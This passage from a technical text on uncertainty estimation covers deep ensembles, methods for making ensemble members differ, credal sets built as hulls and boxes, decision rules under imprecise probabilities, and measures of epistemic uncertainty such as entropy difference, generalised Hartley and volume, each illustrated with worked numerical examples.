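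A wide network might do something similar internally, because each layer combines the outputs of many units. Kirsch tested this with ten-member ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, the ensembles' mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly, because the scores kept their ranking as they shrank. Kirsch cites another study in which wider networks did become worse at OOD detection after training on CIFAR-10. Because scores can shrink with width, a threshold chosen for a small network could miss OOD inputs in a large one, but lower mutual information does not by itself mean worse detection.

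Internal averaging remains a hypothesis. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by masking different weights, and their mutual information nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, though Kirsch grants that it does not prove it. Kirsch also refers to a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, under suitable conditions, all starting weights lead to the same predictions. Those conditions matter, because in the wide networks that Huang and colleagues analyse, each prediction still depends on the network's starting weights. The direct evidence on width comes from very small networks, so it is uncertain how far disagreement shrinks in much larger ones.

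### Why members share errors

Some shared errors come from the training data. Changing the seed can reveal a misleading cue only if the network could have fitted that data just as well without it. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, the ink carries extra information about the diagnosis, and a network that minimises its training loss has to use it. Every member of the ensemble then relies on the ink, whatever its seed, and goes wrong on photographs without it. If the lesion alone predicts the diagnosis just as well, some seeds may lead to reliance on the ink and others to reliance on the lesion, and the members then disagree when the ink is missing.

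The architecture matters most far from the training data. In the straight-line example, every fit was too low at x = 2, whatever the training sample. Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared errors of reward models similarly. Ensembles give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers, but training the language model can push its answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. Shared pretraining adds to the problem by giving all members the same initial internal features. If those features barely distinguish two kinds of input, no member is likely to learn the difference from a small fine-tuning set.

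Some methods avoid this dependence on disagreement by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate several single-network methods of this kind as top-tier for OOD detection and note that they need little compute. They attribute the strength of deep ensembles to members that reach different solutions, which supports Fort and colleagues' conclusion.

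### Other ways to make members differ

Bagging can reveal data uncertainty by training each member on its own bootstrap sample, a resampled version of the training set. Fort and colleagues note that this can make the ensemble worse, for instance when it has few members. Bagging works better with decision trees, whose predictions change abruptly when the data change.

If each bootstrap sample also gets a new seed, the disagreement between networks mixes data and procedural uncertainty. Separating the two requires training several networks on every sample, so 20 samples with five seeds each would take 100 training runs. Huang and colleagues propose a less demanding method called batching, which divides the data into a few groups and retrains on each. They estimate that it takes about as much effort as building one deep ensemble. With either method, the networks can still all agree on a wrong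 prediction for data from a new scanner.

Varying hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, can reveal part of another source of uncertainty, the estimation bias. When members differ in weight decay or length of training, their predictions show how much the answer depends on regularisation. Developers have to find several settings that work well, though, and the benefit may be small. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) review the literature and report that few ways of varying hyperparameters, architectures or datasets achieve more than a modest gain over a standard deep ensemble.

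Different architectures can reveal approximation error if their limitations differ. Abe and colleagues built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks of similar performance. The mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles with equally good members. Choosing stronger members helped far more, although the strongest architectures made very similar predictions. In the 2022 study, mixed ensembles were no more accurate on shifted photographs than expected from their accuracy on familiar ones.

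A more direct approach is to reward members for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs. DivDis (Lee et al., 2022) does this by training one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, while an extra term in the loss pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data. DivDis then uses a few additional labels to help choose the best head.

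D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in the same year, trains members one after another. Each new member has to fit the training labels but contradict the earlier members on unlabelled data. With two classes, let p and q be the probabilities that two members give to the first class. The extra loss is

−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each prediction, differ. If p = 0.9, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 1.71 for q = 0.9 and 0.20 for q = 0.1, so the second member lowers the loss by predicting the opposite class.

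Suppose that in the training photographs every cancerous lesion has an ink mark and no harmless one does. One member can then rely on the ink and another on the lesion without any loss of training accuracy. The two would disagree on unlabelled photographs of unmarked cancerous lesions, and these methods would reward them for it. The methods can therefore capture distributional uncertainty that comes from ambiguous cues, but they need unlabelled data in which the cues point to different labels. Developers who don't know what shift to expect may not have such data. The methods also reward disagreement on clear inputs as well as doubtful ones, so they can make members disagree where there is little uncertainty.

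### When forced disagreement does harm

In a 2023 study, Abe and colleagues argued against rewarding disagreement. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets and added one of four terms, including the mutual information, to the loss to encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward for disagreement lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

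Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident about most inputs. If four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes more or less confident. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.885, and the ensemble's cross-entropy loss rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Abe and colleagues found that the added disagreement fell mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. By contrast, penalising disagreement left 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks at least as good as before.

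The argument against forcing ensemble members to disagree is weaker when their predictions are not close to certainty. Abe and colleagues found that large networks can benefit from forced disagreement in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions during training, also reduced the harm from forced disagreement.

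Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, the experiments also rewarded disagreement on the training images, where the correct answers were known. Rewarding disagreement only on unfamiliar inputs need not disturb correct answers on familiar ones. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can help when other training data are available, but they count D-BAT among the methods whose reported gains come from small networks. They tested accuracy, likelihood and calibration, and their shifted data still belonged to the training classes. The tests leave open whether giving up a little accuracy could make an ensemble better at detecting inputs from outside those classes.

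## Predictions as convex sets of probabilities

Whatever makes an ensemble's members differ, their predictions have to be summarized. Averaging them hides the disagreement, and mutual information reduces it to one number. A credal predictor instead outputs a set of probability distributions, each considered plausible.

### Credal sets

A credal set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. It is also closed, meaning it includes its boundary, so smallest and largest values exist. Its extreme points, or corners, are the distributions that are not weighted averages of others in the set. They describe the set completely, because every other distribution in it is a weighted average of them.

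With three classes, Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw each distribution as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one class. A single point represents precise knowledge of the probabilities, a region represents partial knowledge, and the whole triangle represents complete ignorance.

For an event E, which can be one class or a group of classes, the lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives to E, and the upper probability is the largest. Each determines the other:

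upper P(E) = 1 − lower P(not E)

If A has a probability of at least 0.5, then "not A" has a probability of at most 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each person holds one exact opinion. An ensemble is much like such a committee, since each member makes one exact probabilistic prediction.

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" and worked out how to make decisions with such sets in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) built a general theory on betting prices, in which the lower expectation of a bet is the highest price a person would pay for it. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, point out that Walley's theory does not assume that a true precise distribution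 exists. Work on credal predictors usually assumes one and treats the members of the set as candidates for it, and it makes sense to ask whether a set contains the true distribution only under that assumption.

### The hull and the box

Let pₘₖ be the probability that member m gives to class k. The hull credal set contains all weighted averages of the members' predictions:

hull = {λ₁p₁ + … + λ_M p_M, where every λₘ ≥ 0 and the λₘ sum to 1}

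*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also uses the name "finitely generated credal set" for this construction. The box credal set needs only the smallest and largest probability of each class:

box = {p, where lₖ ≤ pₖ ≤ uₖ for every class k}, with lₖ = minₘ pₘₖ and uₖ = maxₘ pₘₖ

De Campos, Huete and Moral developed the theory of such probability intervals in 1994, and Wang and colleagues build their boxes from ensembles in this way. The three members in the earlier example predicted (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which gives intervals of [0.5, 0.7] for A, [0.1, 0.4] for B and [0.1, 0.3] for C.

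The hull lies inside the box. Any distribution q in the hull gives class k the probability qₖ = λ₁p₁ₖ + … + λ_M p_Mₖ, which is a weighted average of the members' probabilities for that class. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged, so lₖ ≤ qₖ ≤ uₖ for every class, and q is in the box.

The box can be larger than the hull. In the example, the point (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) satisfies all three intervals but lies outside the hull. Only member 1 gives A a probability as high as 0.7, so a weighted average can reach 0.7 for A only by putting all its weight on member 1, which gives B a probability of 0.2, not 0.1. The box includes the point because it allows the highest value for A to be combined with the lowest for B, although no member predicted both. The box's five extreme points are the three predictions plus (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The hull covers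 four sevenths of the box's area.

With two classes, the box and the hull are the same set. The second probability is one minus the first, so a single number determines each distribution, and the box contains every number from the members' smallest to their largest. Each number in that range is a weighted average of the two ends, so it is also in the hull.

The two sets also differ in how easy they are to store and search. Storing a box for K classes takes 2K numbers, regardless of the ensemble's size. Storing a hull takes all M predictions, but a hull has at most M extreme points, while a box can have far more. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) gives an example that, with 20 classes, amounts to letting each class have any probability from 0 to 0.1. Each extreme point assigns 0.1 to ten classes and 0 to the rest, so there are 184,756 of them.

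### When the intervals fit together

A list of intervals might not fit any distribution. At least one distribution fits if and only if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. In the example, the sums are 0.7 and 1.4.

Even then, some bounds may be out of reach. A bound is reachable if some distribution in the set attains it, which for every class k requires

uₖ + (sum of the other classes' lower bounds) ≤ 1

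lₖ + (sum of the other classes' upper bounds) ≥ 1

The first condition means that when class k takes its largest probability, enough probability is left for the other classes to take their smallest. For B in the example, 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1, so the condition holds with equality.

A box made from an ensemble always passes these tests. It contains the members' own predictions, so it isn't empty, and each bound is a probability that some member actually gave. A network that outputs intervals directly offers no such guarantee. *CreINNs* (2024), which describes a network of this kind, therefore gives the formulas for tightening the bounds:

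new uₖ = min(uₖ, 1 − sum of the other lower bounds)

new lₖ = max(lₖ, 1 − sum of the other upper bounds)

*The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) gives an example with unreachable bounds. The probability of x lies in [0.2, 0.8], that of y lies in [0.4, 1], and that of z is exactly 0.3. Since y and z together have probability at least 0.7, the probability of x cannot exceed 0.3. The formulas shrink the intervals to [0.2, 0.3] for x and [0.4, 0.5] for y without changing the set of distributions.

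For reachable intervals, the lower probability of any event E has a simple formula, which Destercke and colleagues take from De Campos and his co-authors:

lower P(E) = max(sum of lₖ over the classes in E, 1 − sum of uₖ over the classes outside E)

In the example, "A or B" has a lower probability of max(0.6, 0.7) = 0.7, and the hull gives the same value. With three classes, the values match for every event, since each event is either a single class or all classes but one.

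With four classes, the box can lose information about events. Suppose two members classify a photograph as a cat, dog, car or truck. One predicts (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and the other (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2). They disagree about which animal and which vehicle are more likely, but both give "animal" a probability of 0.7, and so does every distribution in their hull. In the box, the probability of an animal ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. Destercke and colleagues describe the box as the tightest set of intervals around a credal set, but even these intervals can't represent how the class probabilities depend on one another.

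The extra distributions in the box come from combining bounds, and nothing in the training data supports them in particular. The box's extra width is therefore not clearly an advantage, even though ensembles tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

### Sets compared with a distribution over distributions

A Bayesian describes uncertainty about the class probabilities with a second-order distribution, which assigns weights to the candidate distributions. An ensemble with equal weights on its members is a simple case. A credal set has no weights and only separates plausible candidates from implausible ones. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) grants that a credal set seems less informative, but argues that it has advantages.

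A common argument for credal sets is that a uniform distribution cannot distinguish complete ignorance from exact knowledge that all outcomes are equally likely. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) calls these two states prior ignorance and prior indifference. In this form, the argument works only against a single distribution over outcomes, not against second-order distributions, which differed between the two coin observers who both predicted 1/2.

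*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* applies the argument to second-order distributions, citing Walley. If a mint's coins are known to have chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coin drawn from it has a 20% probability of having a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone with no information about a coin has no basis for this figure, but would be committed to it by using a uniform second-order distribution. Using the credal set of all chances from 0 to 1 avoids that commitment.

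A uniform distribution also depends on the choice of scale. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* illustrates this with a cube of unknown size. If the side is between 1 and 2 metres, the volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres. A uniform distribution over the side gives a 65% chance that the volume is below 4.5, the middle of its range, while a uniform distribution over the volume gives 50%. Sets avoid this problem because the two ranges express the same information.

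With neural networks, people choose a prior over weights or models, but the predictions are class probabilities. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, a uniform distribution over models does not usually produce a uniform distribution over predictions. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) repeats the common criticism that Bayesian methods need a prior, which strongly influences the results.

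Weighting the ensemble members equally is also an assumption. If two more networks made the same prediction as member 1, the average would move from (0.60, 0.23, 0.17) to (0.64, 0.22, 0.14), but the hull and the box would not change.

Sets can also explain choices that no single distribution can. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. A second-order distribution can't explain both preferences in someone who maximises expected winnings, because it averages to a single probability for each colour. With a credal set, red has probability 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3. The lower probabilities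 are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so someone who compares bets by their lower probabilities has both preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a rival explanation, that people suspect the person offering the bet has an advantage, and some experiments in which fewer people had these preferences than is usually thought.

These arguments concern how to represent ignorance and do not imply that a credal set works better in a classifier. Wang and colleagues compared equal weights with boxes made from the same predictions. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking depended on how they turned each representation into a number.

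### Convexity, sharp boundaries and lost weights

A convex set can contain distributions that nobody finds plausible. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. The convex set from 0.2 to 0.8 includes 0.5, which is certainly wrong. The standard reply is that adding the distributions in between changes no lower or upper expectation, because the expectation under an average of two distributions lies between their expectations. As Destercke and colleagues note, bounds on expectations are mathematically equivalent to closed convex sets.

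This reply works only for methods that depend on such bounds. Suppose one can take a sure payment of 0.6, bet on heads, or bet on tails, and a winning bet pays 1. If the chance of heads is 0.5, the sure payment is best. If it is 0.2 or 0.8, one of the bets is best, with an expected value of 0.8. A rule that selects every option that is best under some distribution in the set will therefore give a different answer once the distributions between 0.2 and 0.8 are added. Adding them can also change the set's maximum entropy, since entropy can be highest in the middle. The objection has less force for ensembles, because a deep ensemble normally predicts the average of its members, which lies in the middle.

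Another difficulty is that a credal set has a sharp boundary. In the example, a distribution that gives A a probability of 0.70 counts as fully plausible, while one that gives it 0.71 is excluded. Two exact bounds may be no easier to justify than one exact probability. Lyon (2017) responds by interpreting imprecise probabilities as a model of vague credence, and Hill (2018) defends a decision theory in which confidence in one's beliefs has a separate role.

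Another response restores some of the lost weights. Moral (2013), in *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities*, gives each distribution a degree of possibility based on how probable it made the evidence. For example, a particular sequence of ten tosses with nine heads has a probability of 0.039 if the chance of heads is 0.9, but only 0.001 if the chance is 0.5. Both chances can stay in the set, with 0.5 about 40 times less possible. The resulting graded set is not quite as free of assumptions as a plain one.

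Without weights, learning can even become impossible. *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief* (2013) calls this problem "invincible ignorance". If the set contains every possible prior belief about a coin, some priors give heads a probability near 1 and others a probability near 0. However many tosses follow, some of these priors are extreme enough to barely change, so heads on the next toss still has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses this kind of inertia as a problem for the view that the set should include every belief compatible with the evidence.

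The remedy is to exclude the priors that respond least to data. For example, the set can include only priors with the weight of two earlier tosses, split between heads and tails in any proportion. Before the first toss, the probability of heads still ranges from 0 to 1. After nine heads in ten tosses, it ranges from 9/12 to 11/12, or 0.75 to 0.92. The uniform prior, which counts as one head and one tail, gives the 10/12 of the earlier coin example. Learning is possible again, but it depends on the choice to fix the prior weight at two tosses.

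An ensemble's credal set avoids this inertia because its networks have already learned from the data. But the set ignores how many networks made each prediction, so a single outlier can widen it considerably. If 99 networks predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and one badly trained network predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the outlier moves the average by less than one percentage point for any class, but it stretches the interval for C from the single value 0.1 to [0.1, 0.8]. Adding members cannot shrink the hull or the box, so the width of a set depends partly on how many networks the developers trained.

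### Acting on a credal set

With one distribution, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. With a credal set each option has a range of expected payoffs, and the ranges often overlap. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several ways to extend the rule:

- Maximin chooses the option whose worst expected payoff over the set is highest.
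- E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set.
- Maximality drops an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution.
- Interval dominance drops an option only if its best expected payoff is below the worst of some alternative.

Troffaes tests them on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, with a choice of six bets.

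| Payment for heads | Payment for tails | Expected payment | Rules that select the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
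| 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Maximin picks the sure payment of 2.35, although it is not the best bet under any distribution in the set. The bet on tails is better when the chance of heads is below 0.4, and the bet that pays 3 or 2 is better otherwise. No single bet beats the sure payment under every distribution in the set, so the sure payment is still maximal. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) confirms that E-admissible options are always maximal.

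Troffaes notes that a smaller credal set leaves fewer options under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, while maximin usually picks one option even in complete ignorance. Both reviews mention Teddy Seidenfeld's argument for E-admissibility over maximin for sequences of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga argues more broadly that no promising decision theory for sets satisfies a principle of sequential choice that choices based on single probabilities satisfy. Chandler disputes this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

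To apply maximin and E-admissibility to the three-member ensemble, suppose the input is a medical scan and the classes are A (healthy), B (a minor disease) and C (a serious disease). Reporting the scan as healthy has a loss of 0 if the true class is A, 5 if it is B and 10 if it is C. Referring the patient to a specialist always has a loss of 2.9. The expected loss of reporting "healthy" is 5p_B + 10p_C, which is 2.0 for member 1, 3.0 for member 2 and 3.5 for member 3.

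Maximin compares the worst cases. Over the hull, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of up to 3.5, so maximin selects the referral. Both options are E-admissible, since "healthy" has the lower expected loss according to member 1 and the referral has the lower expected loss according to members 2 and 3. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would choose the referral if its loss fell slightly, to 2.8, while both options would remain E-admissible.

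The choice between hull and box can also change the decision. Suppose the referral has a loss of 3.8. Reporting "healthy" has a lower expected loss under every member's prediction, and therefore throughout the hull. But the box also contains (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), where the expected loss of reporting "healthy" is 4.0. Maximin now recommends "healthy" with the hull and the referral with the box. E-admissibility rules out the referral with the hull but allows it with the box.

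In ordinary classification, where all mistakes are equally bad, these rules can produce a set of classes instead of just one. For the three-member ensemble, the answer is A, because A has a probability of at least 0.5 and no other class exceeds 0.4. Suppose instead that an ensemble has two members, which predict (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Both put A ahead of B by 0.05, so maximality gives A for the hull. The box also contains (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), where B is ahead, so the answer for the box is "A or B". Such an answer is useful if a person can look further into the case, but less so if the system has to act at once.

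A system that needs one answer can instead reduce the set to a single representative distribution. For an ensemble, the obvious choice is the average of the members' predictions, but computing it requires the individual predictions. When only the intervals are available, their midpoints generally don't sum to 1. In the example they are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.20, which add up to 1.05. Dividing the lower bounds by their sum gives a distribution, but it assigns A a probability of 0.714, above A's upper bound.

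Cuzzolin proposes the intersection probability, the only distribution that lies the same fraction β of the way up every interval:

pₖ = lₖ + β(uₖ − lₖ), with β = (1 − Σ lₖ) / Σ (uₖ − lₖ)

In the example, β = 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, which gives an intersection probability of (0.586, 0.229, 0.186). The members' average is (0.600, 0.233, 0.167). The two are close, but with a referral cost of 2.9 they lead to different decisions about the scan. Reporting "healthy" has an expected cost of 2.83 under the average, which favors reporting, and 3.00 under the intersection probability, which favors referral.

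Cuzzolin uses the same fraction for every class because nothing in the intervals justifies treating one class differently from another. However, the result depends on which intervals describe the set of distributions. Raising B's upper bound from 0.4 to 0.9 would leave the set unchanged, because A and C together have probability at least 0.6. But β would fall to 0.25 and the intersection probability would become (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Tightening the bounds first removes this ambiguity, and an ensemble's intervals are already tight.

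## Measuring the uncertainty in a credal set

OOD detection and selective classification both rank inputs by uncertainty, so a credal predictor has to reduce each set to one number. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which can rank the same two sets differently. The box for the earlier three-member ensemble has the intervals [0.5, 0.7] for A, [0.1, 0.4] for B and [0.1, 0.3] for C.

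### The entropy difference

A widely used measure, which Abellán, Klir and Moral proposed in 2006, is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest:

entropy difference = max H(p) − min H(p), over all p in the set

Entropy is highest where the probabilities are most equal. In a box, the maximum-entropy distribution gives every class the same probability c, or the bound nearest to c if the class's interval excludes it. Here c is 0.25, which is within the intervals for B and C, but A's lower bound is 0.5. The maximum is therefore at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with 1.50 bits. The minimum is always at an extreme point, because a weighted average of two distributions never has less entropy than both of them. The extreme points (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) share the lowest value, 1.16 bits, so the entropy difference of the box is 1.50 − 1.16 = 0.34 bits. The hull doesn't contain (0.5, 0.25, 0.25),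 so its maximum is lower, at 1.44 bits near (0.54, 0.27, 0.19), and its entropy difference is 0.28 bits.

The entropy difference depends only on the highest and lowest entropies in the set, so sets of very different shape can get the same score. With two classes, the intervals [0, 0.5] and [0, 1] both score 1 bit, although the first rules out half of the possible values and the second represents complete ignorance. Wang and colleagues point out in their comparison of set-based and distribution-based representations that any three-class set containing the centre of the triangle and one of its corners has the same entropy difference. For example, the line from (1, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) scores 1.58 bits. Everywhere on this line, B and C are equally probable and A is at least as probable as either, yet the whole triangle, which represents complete ignorance, gets the same score.

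The score also depends on where the set lies. The intervals [0.1, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.5] are equally wide, but the first scores 0.25 bits and the second 0.03, because entropy changes quickly near certainty and slowly near 1/2. Disagreement close to the boundary between two classes, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong, therefore adds little to the score.

### The generalised Hartley measure

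If all that someone knows is that the true class is one of n candidates, Hartley's measure of their ignorance is log₂ n, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find the answer. A credal set usually holds partial information about many groups of classes at once. Abellán and Moral's generalised Hartley measure, from 2000, is a weighted sum over all of these groups:

GH = Σ m(Q) log₂ |Q|

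Here Q is a group of classes and |Q| the number of classes in it. The weight m(Q), called the mass of Q, is the part of its lower probability that smaller groups do not account for:

m(Q) = lower P(Q) − (sum of the masses of all smaller groups inside Q)

| Group | Lower probability | Mass | log₂ of size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
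| A or B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A or C | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.16 |

For "A or B", the mass is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1. This probability belongs to A or B, but how it divides between them is not yet known. The contributions add up to 0.36 bits.

The hull also scores 0.36, because the measure uses only lower probabilities, and the hull and the box have the same ones when there are three classes. With four classes the scores can differ. For the earlier photograph of a cat, dog, car or truck, the box scores 0.43 and the hull 0.37. Some of the masses in that example are negative (in the hull, "cat, dog or car" has a mass of −0.1), so they no longer make sense as shares of probability.

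Each mass depends on the masses of all smaller groups, so the calculation needs a lower probability for every possible group of classes. This is manageable for ten classes, which form 1,024 groups, but not for a hundred, which form about 10³⁰. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe goes through every group and, for each one, every group inside it, which takes about 59,000 steps per input for ten classes.

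### Maximum mean imprecision and average width

Maximum mean imprecision, which Chau, Caprio and Muandet introduced in 2025, is the largest gap between upper and lower probability for any event:

MMI = max over events E of [upper P(E) − lower P(E)]

An event has the same gap as its complement, so with three classes the measure is the width of the widest interval. In the example, B has the widest interval, and the box scores 0.30. For a hull with any number of classes, the measure equals the largest total variation distance between two members, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Members 2 and 3 are furthest apart, with differences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which again gives 0.30. Finding this maximum only requires comparing all pairs of members. For a box, a direct search would have to check every event, but computing an upper bound takes time proportional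 to the number of classes.

The drawback is that the score depends on only one event. Two members that predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) give C the same probability, and their score is 0.30. The box with intervals [0.2, 0.5], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.6] has the same score, although all three probabilities are uncertain. The generalised Hartley measure distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.30 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

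Average interval width is the simplest measure. In the example, it is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.23. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses it to compare the sizes of credal sets, on the grounds that the entropy difference reflects size only indirectly. The average can't distinguish a hull from its box, because both have the same intervals by construction. It also shrinks as classes are added. If two classes out of a hundred have intervals of width 0.5 and the other probabilities are known exactly, the average is 0.01, whereas it would be 0.5 for those two classes alone. This doesn't affect the ranking of inputs within one dataset, but it rules out comparisons between datasets with different numbers of classes.

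With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure, maximum mean imprecision and average width all equal the length of the interval. Only the entropy difference gives a different value.

### Axioms, and the case against volume

Perhaps the most obvious way to measure a set is by its volume, which is a length for two classes and an area for three. The example's box covers 7% of the triangle of all distributions and its hull covers 4%. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic* *Uncertainty?*, check volume against a list of axioms, most of them from earlier work on credal sets. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should

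- never be negative, and have an upper limit;
- change only slightly when the set changes slightly;
- never be lower for a set than for a smaller set inside it;
- fall to zero as the upper and lower probabilities of every event come together;
- give a pair of outcomes no more uncertainty than the two outcomes have separately;
- give exactly the sum when the two outcomes are independent;
- stay the same when the set is shifted or rotated.

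The fourth axiom replaces an older one, which required the measure to equal the distribution's entropy when the credal set contains only one distribution. That would suit a measure of total uncertainty, but such a set has no epistemic uncertainty.

The last axiom requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a credal set is shifted or rotated. It covers a property from *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022). For two classes, that paper considers two ways to make an interval more uncertain, widening it and moving it closer to 1/2. Moving it makes the outcome harder to predict but doesn't change how precisely its probability is known. The entropy difference fails this axiom because it differs between [0.1, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.5], which have the same width. Generalised Hartley, maximum mean imprecision and average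 width don't change under a shift, since a shift moves the upper and lower probability of each event by the same amount. With three or more classes, they can change under rotation. That seems a minor fault, because rotating a set mixes the probabilities of different classes in a way that has no clear meaning for a classifier.

For two classes, volume satisfies all the axioms except additivity for independent outcomes, which Sale and colleagues prove only in special cases, such as when one of the two outcomes is already certain. With three classes, volume can be zero even when there is uncertainty. Members 1 and 2 both give C a probability of 0.1, so if the ensemble loses member 3, the box and the hull collapse to the same line, which has zero area. Yet the probability of A still ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. With more classes, hulls normally have zero volume. Five predictions span at most four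 dimensions, while distributions over ten classes fill nine, so the hull of a five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 always has zero volume.

Measuring each set in its own dimension, with length for lines and area for triangles, can give a set a lower score than one of its subsets. The line between members 1 and 2 would score 0.28, but the three-member hull, which contains that line, would score only 0.03. Sale and colleagues also try replacing a flat set with a full-dimensional one of matching volume, but the score can then jump as a triangle flattens into a line.

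Volume also becomes very sensitive to small changes in the set as the number of classes grows. If a set shrinks by 5% in every direction, it keeps 95% of its volume with two classes, 63% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred. Sale and colleagues make the same point with a theorem on how volume concentrates near the boundary of a set. They consider this a serious problem because the exact boundary of a credal set is often a fairly arbitrary choice.

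The measures disagree most clearly about the line from a corner to the centre:

| Set | Entropy difference | Generalised Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision | Average width | Share of the triangle's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of the three members | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 4% |
| Box of the three members | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 7% |
| Line from a corner to the centre | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0% |
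| Whole triangle | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The line is the most certain of the four sets when measured by area, but as uncertain as complete ignorance when measured by entropy difference. The other three measures put it in between, which seems right.

### What the entropy difference costs to compute

To find the highest entropy in a box, an optimiser searches over K class probabilities, and each step takes time proportional to K, however many members the ensemble has. In a hull, it searches over the weights of the M members, and each step takes time proportional to M × K because it computes the weighted average of their predictions. The lowest entropy in a hull is easy to find because it is the entropy of one member's prediction. In a box, it lies at an extreme point, but there may be a great many of these, and Wang and colleagues use a numerical optimiser for this too. Such a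 search can end at the wrong point. In the interval [0.3, 0.6], a local search for the minimum that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.6, where the entropy is 0.97 bits, and misses the 0.88 bits at 0.3.

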